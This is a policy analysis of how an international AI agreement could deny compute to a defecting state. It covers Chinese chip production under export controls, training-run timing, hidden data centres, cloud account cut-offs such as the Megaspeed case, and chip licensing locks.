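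Smuggled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is even harder to count. Epoch AI estimated the amount from the unusually high revenue of two distributors suspected of diverting HBM, assuming that this revenue came from smuggling and that the memory sold for $15 per gigabyte. It calls the result highly speculative. According to Popa's account of a Reuters report, HBM from unofficial channels can cost Chinese buyers several times more, which is at least some evidence that the controls work.

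### What China makes in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and sorts them by the memory they use, which is currently the scarcest part.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
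| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Together these chips amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips amount to 23 million, so Huawei makes less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of China's domestic production, which would put the whole country at around 1.1 million. Nvidia had 67% of world AI compute capacity at the end of 2025, according to a figure cited by the American Action Forum. If its share of 2026 production is similar, the world is making about 34 million H100-equivalents this year, roughly 3% of them from Chinese designers.

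China's share of existing chips looks somewhat larger. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Chinese owners held 1.12 million, or 5.5%. Another 3.36 million belonged to small or unknown owners. Even if all of those were secretly Chinese-owned, China's share would have been 22%.

HBM limits Chinese AI chip production more than processors do. SemiAnalysis calculated that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it gave them all its advanced capacity. Only 20% to 30% of CXMT's most advanced memory chips work, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, according to Popa. One of Reuters' sources said the chips, sold as HBM3E, performed more like the previous generation. CXMT planned to begin limited production by the end of 2026, and in late November no Chinese company was making HBM in volume, according to *China's memory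 giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Huawei and three other Chinese chip designers raised their prices by 20% to 50% in September as memory costs rose. One of those three, Cambricon, had a target of 500,000 AI chips for the year, but it competes with Huawei for SMIC wafers and also needs scarce HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500000 AI chips in 2026*.

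China's progress in lithography has been faster than some forecasters expected. In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put commercial-scale Chinese production of immersion DUV machines in the mid-2030s. A month later, according to the ChinaTechNews report *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), news broke that a state-backed Shanghai company would deliver its first machines within the year to SMIC, CXMT and a third chipmaker. ASML's shares fell more than 7% in a day. The forecast may still be right. The company, Shanghai Aishengna, had delivered five machines designed for 28-nanometre chips, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). James puts China's output at five machines a year, against ASML's 130, and reports a projection that a Chinese scanner good enough for 7-nanometre chips will not be ready until 2038.

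Another Shanghai firm, SMEE, says it sources more than 90% of the key components in its chipmaking lithography systems from within China (DIGITIMES, *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing*, 2026). This is weak evidence that SMEE can do without foreign suppliers, because the remaining components may include the ones that are hardest to make.

### Slower hardware, faster substitution

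There is strong evidence that the controls slowed China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's best chip of 2026 has about half the performance of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and it went back to Nvidia. Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, Epoch AI expects it would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. Smuggling in ten times that much memory would raise that share to only about 11%.

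There is also good evidence that the controls sped up China's search for substitutes. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) reports that Huawei has brought its next major AI chip forward by three quarters, though it appeared in Global Times, a state newspaper that favours this reading. More neutral evidence also supports it. CXMT raised $8.6 billion on the Shanghai stock exchange in July 2026, partly to expand production. Huang says Nvidia's market share in China has fallen to zero, which leaves Huawei with customers who would once have bought elsewhere. Epoch AI thinks those customers could help Huawei fix its software, as demanding American laboratories have long done for Nvidia. James reports that Chinese toolmakers now outsell the American firm KLA in etching and deposition equipment, but this is a weak comparison because KLA mainly sells inspection tools.

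These two readings are compatible. China had set out to build its own chip industry well before 2022, so the controls only partly explain that effort, but they gave Chinese firms a protected market and a much stronger reason to buy from each other. They also kept the industry well behind its foreign competitors. The American Action Forum draws a similar lesson from the Cold War, when Western controls delayed Soviet bloc technology but didn't prevent it.

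How useful the delay is to an AI agreement depends on the agreement's goal. Epoch AI also describes an optimistic scenario in which China greatly expands its memory production and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is far below the nearly 100 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028, but more than half of what Nvidia is making in 2026. A delay of four years or more may satisfy a government that wants to stay ahead of China, but it would be too short for an authority trying to keep everyone below a fixed limit, because Huawei could be producing at this scale by 2030.

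China's domestic supply is already large by the standards of the draft treaty. The 990,000 Ascend chips with Chinese HBM or non-HBM memory come to about 500,000 H100-equivalents a year, or nearly 10,000 a week, and 10,000 H100s would pass the treaty's training limit in days. Three-quarters of these Chinese chips have slow memory and are meant for running models, so they would do much worse in training than the H100s they are counted as. Still, cutting off foreign supplies in 2026 would not keep China below such a limit.

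The United States denied China chips and equipment at the same time, so the effects are hard to separate, but they differ in kind. Refusing chips reduced the computing power that Chinese laboratories could buy right away, and it pushed customers to Huawei. These controls were also evaded the most, since a server fits on a pallet and anyone with electricity can use it. Refusing equipment has so far done little to reduce the number of processors SMIC can make, but it has held them to older, less efficient designs, and an EUV machine is harder to smuggle than a server. Refusing HBM had some effects of each, since buyers could stockpile and smuggle it like chips, but the controls also limited domestic production, as equipment controls do.

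The best measure therefore seems to depend on whether the defector can make its own chips. Most countries have no advanced fabs, so refusing to sell them finished chips would stop new supply, apart from smuggling. Against a state with its own chip industry, equipment controls have to be in place years before the breach, which is why the draft by Scher and colleagues restricts equipment sales even between members. Once such a state defects, the quickest remaining options are probably to cut off memory, photoresist and servicing.

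The Chinese case is a poor guide to whether a cut-off would change a government's mind. The United States and its allies imposed these controls for their own advantage while continuing to build bigger AI systems themselves. China had broken no agreement, and nobody promised to resume sales if it stopped training large models. Its leaders could reasonably conclude that the aim was to keep China behind no matter what it did, and that the only remedy was to make everything at home. A state under an agreement that also bound its suppliers could instead comply, so it might invest less in replacing them. But a state that had seen what happened to China might also build its own fabs before signing anything.

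## How far a defector could get with the chips it already has

An embargo leaves a defector with the chips it already has, so whether a cut-off comes in time depends on how long the defector would need to train the forbidden system on them.

### How long a training run takes

The length of a training run is

T = C / (N × f × u)

where C is the number of operations the run needs, N is the number of chips, f is the number of operations each chip can perform per second, and u is the share of that capacity the run actually uses. The last figure is well below 1, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

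At 40% utilization, 100,000 H100-equivalents, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, together perform 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP a second. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would therefore take them 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A run ten times larger would take about 290 days, as would the original run on a tenth of the chips.

| H100-equivalents | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
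|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 290 days | 79 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 290 days |
| 1,500,000 | 28 minutes | 2 days | 19 days |

The last row represents a data centre the size of Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of that capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, which almost exactly matches the 100,000-chip row. It could in theory finish a 10<sup>26</sup> run in four weeks, but it would probably take much longer, given the trouble DeepSeek had training on Huawei's chips.

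The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which would take 100,000 chips about five months. Developers often keep these figures secret, so newer runs may well be larger. Nesov estimates in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* that a frontier model of 2026, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, used 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. This is one commentator's inference, based mostly on the hardware available. If it is right, 100,000 chips would need just over a year to train such a model.

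Companies seldom plan training runs that long. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer can start later with better chips and methods and still finish sooner. A defector under embargo can't count on getting better chips, so it has less reason to wait.

The formula is only a rough guide. An H100 can do about twice as many operations a second in coarser, 8-bit arithmetic, which would halve these times. But the formula covers only the final run, and developers use a lot of compute on experiments first. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and used roughly half its compute that year to serve customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments. A government could reassign the chips that serve customers, but its project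 could skip many of the experiments only if it copied a known recipe instead of trying to go beyond the frontier.

The size of the final training run has also become a less reliable sign of what a model can do. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute in its final run than the earlier GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, although its development as a whole probably used more.

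### Whether a cut-off can arrive in time

Denial prevents a system from being built only if

detection time + decision time + time for the cut-off to take effect < breakout time

Expelling inspectors reveals a defection almost immediately. If the defector has 100,000 chips and needs 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the other states then have at most 29 days to agree on a response and make it work. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would use up five of those days waiting for the accused state's explanation.

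The third term is the hardest to satisfy with an embargo on new chips. A run that needs no more chips will finish on schedule however quickly suppliers act, and even a defector counting on deliveries may not be delayed much. Suppose it starts with 100,000 H100-equivalents and expects 10,000 more each week, roughly what China can make without foreign high-bandwidth memory. It would finish a 10<sup>26</sup> run in 25 days if it put every new chip to work immediately, or in 29 days if suppliers stopped all deliveries from the first day.

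An embargo delays a larger project more. With the same deliveries, a 10<sup>27</sup> run would take about 143 days, and an embargo from the first day would lengthen that to 290 days. But an embargo that began ten weeks late would add less than three weeks to the 143 days, because by then the defector would have doubled its stock of chips.

The numbers are worse for the United States. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* projects that an American national project could bring together about 27 million H100-equivalents. If it could use them all on one run, which would be very hard, it would reach 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in about 26 hours, faster than any international body could meet and organise an embargo.

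An embargo on new chips can prevent a defector from building an AI system only if it has too few chips to build it already. Otherwise, an agreement has to limit in advance how many chips each state can gather for one project, or find a way to stop installed chips from being used.

### How slowly the stock wears out

Chips fail, so an embargo eventually reduces the stock as well. The best public evidence on the failure rate comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s in 2024. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions*, faulty processors interrupted the run 148 times over 54 days, and faulty memory another 72 times. Those 220 faults equal 1.3% of the chips, a rate of about 9% a year.

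If 9% of the remaining chips die each year, half are left after about 7.3 years. The true loss may be slower, because an interruption doesn't always mean a chip has died. Technicians can restart or repair some chips, and a defector could strip broken servers for parts.

Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* gives a higher rate, one failure per H100 every 50,000 hours. If every failure were permanent, half the stock would be gone in four years. But this rate nearly matches that of all 419 unexpected interruptions in Meta's run, including those caused by faulty cables and network switches, so it probably overstates how many chips die.

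Chip failures at either rate would do little to stop a training run that takes months, but they matter more to an agreement meant to last for decades. At 9% a year, only 15% of the chips would still work after twenty years, and probably fewer, since old hardware tends to fail more often. This assumes that the coalition could maintain its embargo for that long and that the defector couldn't make replacements.

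### Better methods make old chips go further

Meanwhile, the remaining chips become more useful, because better algorithms and training data keep reducing the compute needed to train an equally capable model. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the effective capacity of a stock that loses 9% of its chips a year still multiplies by about 2.7 (0.91 × 3) annually.

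Newer estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts it at about 1.6× a year if data and model size stay the same. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds gains of 4× to 8× a year across two generations of Meta's Llama models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. The highest estimate is from MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

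| Yearly fall in compute needed | Yearly growth in what a frozen stock can do | Time until 10,000 chips can do what 100,000 do today |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 1.5 times | 6 years |
| 3 times | 2.7 times | 2.3 years |
| 10 times | 9 times | 1 year |
| 60 times | 55 times | 7 months |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Gundlach's figure leaves out gains from better data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for most of the improvement. One way to get better data is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. An early distilled model, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. MIRI's figure tracks the least compute anyone has used to reach a given level of capability, so it includes how quickly other developers catch up after one has reached that level.

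A defector that is catching up with the leaders could gain very quickly, because it can learn from models that already exist. Once it tries to build something more capable than any existing model, it has no better model to learn from and would probably progress more slowly. If everyone else has stopped at the agreed limit, the defector will soon reach that point.

Progress on a frozen stock of chips should also be slower because the most important algorithmic improvements save proportionally more compute in larger training runs, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Transformers, the network design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design in small runs of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP, and 26 times less in runs thirty times larger. Two improvements of this kind account for 88% of the efficiency gains the paper reconstructs, measured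 on a logarithmic scale at 2023 levels of compute. A developer gets their full benefit only by building ever larger clusters, which an embargo is meant to prevent. However, the paper's experiments used at most about 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, and it extrapolates from them to runs 100,000 times larger.

So a threefold gain each year is a reasonable figure for planning, but a treaty that depended on it would be fragile. Even at Gundlach's low rate, a frozen stock of chips becomes more capable every year.

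### Why some proposals would restrict research

The draft treaty limits research as well as hardware mainly because research could reduce the compute needed for a dangerous model. If that requirement falls to a third each year, the treaty's limit of 16 unmonitored H100s would have to drop to about five after one year and to less than one after three to give the same protection. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider wrong in any case.

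Another worry is that the compute AI needs could drop suddenly, without the warning a steady decline would give. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress in one step. An entirely different approach to AI might need far less compute from the start.

Scher and colleagues think governments could enforce the research restrictions because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. An unfamiliar method in one of those runs would be evidence of forbidden research.

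A research ban does little to restrain a state that has already defected, because that state's own researchers can carry on. But it can keep the rest of the world from publishing improvements that the defector could copy, and reduce how much the defector knows when it starts. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how much such restrictions would slow the fall in required compute, and recommend further research.

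A defector could also use its existing AI to do the research. Scher and colleagues warn that AI able to automate much of AI development might find efficiency gains large enough to offset hardware restrictions. Whether progress would then keep accelerating depends on how much each increase in research effort improves the software. Epoch AI reports that estimates of this return fall on both sides of the level needed. The need to test new methods in ever larger runs might slow progress, especially for a defector with a fixed stock of chips, because chips running AI researchers can't train a new model at the same time.

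### Finding hidden data centres

A more careful defector would leave the inspectors in place and train its model at a site they don't know about. The timing test would then depend mostly on how long it takes to find the site, since the training run may finish before anyone knows there is a violation to respond to.

Koopmanschap and Barten examined how well public methods would find such a site. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in its count to the companies that own them. Most of the rest can probably be traced too, leaving on the order of a million without a known owner. But tracing a chip to its owner doesn't show where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres, which covers only large sites, accounts for 15% of the chips.

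Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents produces about 10 megawatts of heat and needs large chillers or a row of cooling towers, which look out of place on a building of only about 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. In one test, a program searching satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones, although the test included only four of those.

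Electricity records are less useful, because cryptocurrency mines also draw large amounts of power around the clock and a defector's utilities are unlikely to hand over their records.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection works well for sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them. They can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though sites near the upper end would be difficult to conceal. The 10,000 figure rests on one public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

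A hidden site at the lower end of that range would need about 290 days for a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run, long enough for an informer to come forward, while one at the upper end would need about 29 days. The limit in the draft treaty is much harder to police, because the 100 chips in that shipping container could reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 290 days. Given the limit's safety margin, a single breach of this size might not matter much. But as methods improve, sites that satellites can't recognise will be able to train more dangerous models.

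A defector could also divide one training run among several sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run. Twenty of them would have 100,000 chips, but each would draw only about 5 megawatts, too little for satellites to detect the site reliably.

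Splitting training across sites can slow it down, because the sites have to keep exchanging updates to the model's weights over connections much slower than the cables inside a single building. If that cut the useful share of capacity from 40% to 20%, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take 58 days instead of 29. Running twenty sites also requires more staff and suppliers, any of whom might reveal the project.

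Scher and Thiergart recommend following chips from the factory, which they expect to be more reliable than searching for secret buildings. If inspectors can account for every new chip, they need to search for hidden stock only once, when the agreement begins. But an error in that search could last for years, because chips wear out slowly.

They also suggest limiting how much data can pass in and out of each group of chips. Answering users' questions requires transferring little data, mostly text, while distributed training requires transferring a great deal. A group of 128 chips with a narrow outside connection could therefore keep serving users but would be nearly useless for a large training run across many groups. Inspectors would need physical access to install and monitor the limits. A state that expelled the inspectors could presumably remove the limits and reconnect its chips, but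 this would take time and give other states more warning.

### The models a defector keeps

A defector keeps the models it has already trained, and it can download open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a score that the best public closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

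Other measures show a somewhat wider gap. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its general index of capabilities, and its *Data Insights* gives six to seven months for cybersecurity. These comparisons leave out models that companies have built but not released, so the gap to the true frontier is probably wider. But a defector a few months behind would still have very capable AI on the day it defects, and nobody can recall copies already downloaded.

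A defector can also improve these models without repeating the most expensive part of training. Moonshot, for example, made Kimi K3.1 Pro by further training Kimi K3, which it had released only three months earlier (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). A defector with 1,000 H100-equivalents could reach the draft treaty's limit on such further training in three days.

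Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement has to come into force before anyone trains a model that can cause a catastrophe just by running. Once such a model exists, inspectors would have to control what people run on chips as well as what they train. An embargo's limit on how many copies a defector can run at once also loosens over time. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms make AI of a given ability about three times cheaper to run each year, so even as its chips wear out, a defector could run nearly three times as many copies each year as the year before.

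## Cutting off rented computing and switching off installed chips

An embargo on new chips can't stop a training run that already has enough of them. Two other methods act on hardware that is already running, and either could work within hours or days. A company that rents out computing can close a defector's account, and an authority could refuse to renew a licence that a chip needs to keep running. Cloud companies routinely close accounts, but for AI chips, this kind of licensing exists only as a design.

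### How a provider cuts off a customer

A developer without enough chips can rent them from a cloud provider, a company that sells access to its data centres over the internet. Before opening a large account, a careful provider checks the customer's company registration and means of payment and tries to find out who ultimately owns the company, much as banks do. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report any large training runs, but the Biden administration left office without finishing the rule.

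A cloud provider can see how many chips a customer uses, for how long, and how much data passes between them. A big training run is fairly easy to recognise because it keeps thousands of chips exchanging data around the clock for weeks, whereas the load from answering users' questions rises and falls with the time of day. The provider can see this pattern without reading the customer's files, which it usually promises not to do. It can therefore tell that the customer is probably training a large model, but not what the model is for.

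The provider can close the account in minutes by cancelling the customer's passwords and digital keys, stopping its programs and blocking access to its stored files. A customer whose only copy of a half-trained model is in the provider's storage loses the model too. But a terabyte of weights takes about 13 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit-a-second connection, so a customer that expected to be cut off could copy its progress elsewhere every day and resume training once it found other chips.

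A cloud provider can take much longer to notice misuse than to close the account. In August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft examined its own business records, without opening the customer's files, and found evidence that supported parts of the report. It disabled some of the unit's services seven weeks after the story appeared. By then, according to The Guardian, the unit had moved the data.

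A provider also needs control of the building. If the data centre is in the defector's territory, the defector's government can order the local staff to keep it running, or take it over. The foreign owner might still disable some software remotely, but the defector would have the chips. Closing accounts therefore works mainly against a defector that uses data centres abroad, and only if the host countries cooperate.

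### Megaspeed

Chinese AI companies could use data centres abroad to rent the American chips they were not allowed to buy. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley traces this gap to a 2009 opinion by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency. The agency concluded that its export regulations did not cover providing computing power over the cloud, and repeated this position in 2014.

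Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of smuggling chips into China, also rented out chips. Its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, according to a New York Times report cited in Tan (2026), *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*. If the chips stayed in Johor, the arrangement was probably legal at the time.

*Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (ABC News, 2026) gives the official timeline. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. A month later Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company together. But the department did not blacklist Megaspeed until November 23, 2026, about 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it.

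The delay seems to have been mostly political. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four government agencies had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed, but the Commerce Department, which was in charge, had not (AsiaOne, *US to curb China's access to AI chips*, 2026). President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. The evidence against Megaspeed is also incomplete. Singapore's police had found no offence by mid-November, though their investigation continued (The Straits Times, *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024*, 2026). Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws, including American export controls.

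In the timing test for denial, most of the delay here comes from deciding whether to act. One government could act alone and had been investigating for about two years, but it still hesitated because it wanted good relations with China. An authority that needs several governments to agree could easily take longer, unless its members agree in advance on which evidence triggers a cut-off.

### The American rule of November 16, 2026

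The government closed much of the legal gap with a new rule a week before it blacklisted Megaspeed. Days earlier, Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule was meant to bring controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments.

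The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts rented computing by controlling the chips that providers rent out. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that supplies a "significant volume" of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or Cuba. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places, such as a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company. Officials will judge applications case by case, and data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters must all investigate who owns and controls their customers.

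The rule still applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive. Its owner or operator would then need a licence too, even if it had no part in the original purchase, as Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The threshold for a significant volume is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 does roughly 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000, and the threshold equals about 750 H100s. At 40% utilization, that many chips would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but they could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> in about 39 days. The American threshold is low enough to keep a company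 from training a frontier model on rented chips, but too high to enforce that treaty.

Data centres that share work over a network count as one under the rule. A Chinese company might still rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected providers, but it would struggle to use them for a single training run.

A bigger weakness may be the exemption for commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. The same chips can train a language model, so the exemption depends on the operator knowing what its customer is doing. The rule also appears to cover only overseas data centres, because the chips in American ones were never exported.

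The rule's other main part requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, because the department considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The department also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with consequences including import restrictions and new licence requirements for chips.

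All this took effect on November 19, but data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that miss the deadline face future export restrictions. Ninety days is a reasonable time for a business to find new customers, but it is also long enough for 100,000 H100-equivalents to finish three consecutive training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. An agreement meant to stop a defector would have to suspend the service first and consider licence applications afterwards.

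### Landlords and host governments

The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which bars the company from buying American-made chips (Revell 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). It also listed six related companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Within a day, Malaysia's government had operators told not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services (Mustaffa 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*).

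Speedmatrix also depended on landlords for space and electricity. One of them, DayOne, contacted its lenders the day after the blacklisting and planned to end its contracts with Speedmatrix within 90 days, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *DayOne Cuts Ties With Megaspeed's Malaysian Unit as Nvidia Chip Fallout Widens* (Faisal, 2026). DayOne was the second landlord to drop the company. A cut-off can therefore succeed even if the chips' owner refuses to help, because whoever runs the building can turn off the power.

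DayOne had rented 18 megawatts to Speedmatrix. That would power roughly 18,000 H100-equivalents at about one kilowatt each, the ratio Koopmanschap and Barten use for data centres. If those chips kept training for the whole 90 days, they could perform about 5.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, more than fifty times the draft treaty's limit. Nobody has suggested that Speedmatrix's customers were doing this, but the delay would matter a great deal if they were.

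Malaysia cooperated although it had much to lose. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. A former manager of a Malaysian data centre project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in South-east Asia "may not happen" because of the new rules. But the United States is Malaysia's largest foreign investor and supplies the chips. An authority without that kind of influence might wait longer for a response.

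### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

In the clearest recent example of a sudden service cut-off, Microsoft suspended the email and Teams messaging of Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, on July 22, 2025. Four days earlier, the European Union had imposed sanctions on Nayara, which is 49% owned by the Russian state company Rosneft. Nayara complained that it had received no warning and sued in the Delhi High Court on July 28. Microsoft restored the services two days later.

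Microsoft's cut-off took effect immediately and reached a company in a country that had not joined the sanctions. But within days Nayara had moved its email to Rediff, an Indian provider. It could also ask an Indian court for help because Microsoft does business in India. If an agreement relied on cloud companies, courts in the defector's country or a friendly host country might order them to reopen an account.

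Finding 10,000 spare AI chips is much harder than finding another email service, so a company cut off in the middle of a training run couldn't expect to resume within days. The case's possible effect on other customers is more worrying, because a government that sees a foreign company switch off a refinery's email has a reason to keep its own important systems with domestic providers. For AI, that means using data centres at home, which a foreign company can't cut off by closing an account. Each cut-off may therefore reduce the number of customers that later ones can reach.

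### Chips that need a licence to run

A lock inside the chip could work even in the defector's own territory. James Petrie described the simplest version in a 2024 paper on offline licensing. It uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone can use to check that a message came from that holder.

The licensing body writes a short message that names one chip and gives it a budget, such as a number of operations, and signs the message with its secret key. The chip's owner then loads this signed licence onto the chip. Petrie calls this offline because it doesn't require an internet connection; somebody could carry the file in on a memory stick. Firmware, the basic software that controls the chip, checks the signature and adds the budget to a counter in protected memory. The counter falls as the chip works. When it reaches zero, the chip shuts down or runs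 very slowly until the owner loads a new licence.

To cut off a defector, the licensing body only has to stop signing renewal licences. Disconnecting its data centres from the internet doesn't help the defector, because the chips need a new licence to keep running after the current one expires. A revocation order could stop a connected chip within seconds, but a defector could block the order by disconnecting the chip. Renewal licences are therefore more useful against a government.

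A renewal licence stops a chip sooner when less of the budget remains. The figures below show how much training a defector could do at 40% utilization if it broke the agreement immediately after renewing all its licences.

| Budget lasts for | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
| 1 week | 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
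| 30 days | 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 1.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
| 90 days | 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |

If a dangerous system needed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, monthly licences would expire too late to stop a cluster of 100,000 chips from training it. Weekly licences would stop the training about a quarter of the way through. Even daily licences would not enforce the draft treaty's limit on a cluster of that size. But with shorter licences, every lawful user would have to renew more often, and a technical fault or a strike at the licensing body would start shutting down hospitals and banks sooner.

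A budget counted in operations also lets a defector hoard by leaving its chips half idle for months, collecting licences as usual, and saving the unused operations for its forbidden run. The licensing body could limit this by checking each chip's remaining balance before topping it up. It could also add an expiry date, but a chip with no outside connection would then need a clock its owner can't reset.

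### Locks that can tell one use from another

Offline licensing is crude because it stops a chip's permitted work along with the forbidden training run. In 2025 Petrie and several co-authors proposed a more selective version called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. A second, smaller processor would sit beside the AI chip and monitor its work. It would store rules that the parties to an agreement had approved and block work that broke them. A sealed enclosure would protect both processors and detect attempts to open it.

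Such a chip could keep running a hospital's model but block its own use in a training run above the agreed limit. It could also provide other states with evidence that it had followed the rules, without revealing the model or the data. Because the rules are software, the parties could lower the limit as training methods improve.

Telling the uses apart is difficult. A developer might disguise a large run as many small ones, so the processors would have to keep records and compare them across thousands of chips. More complicated rules also give an attacker more mistakes to look for. Petrie and colleagues were more optimistic than Scher and colleagues, and suggested that systems of this kind could be in use by 2027.

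### What exists and what can be added later

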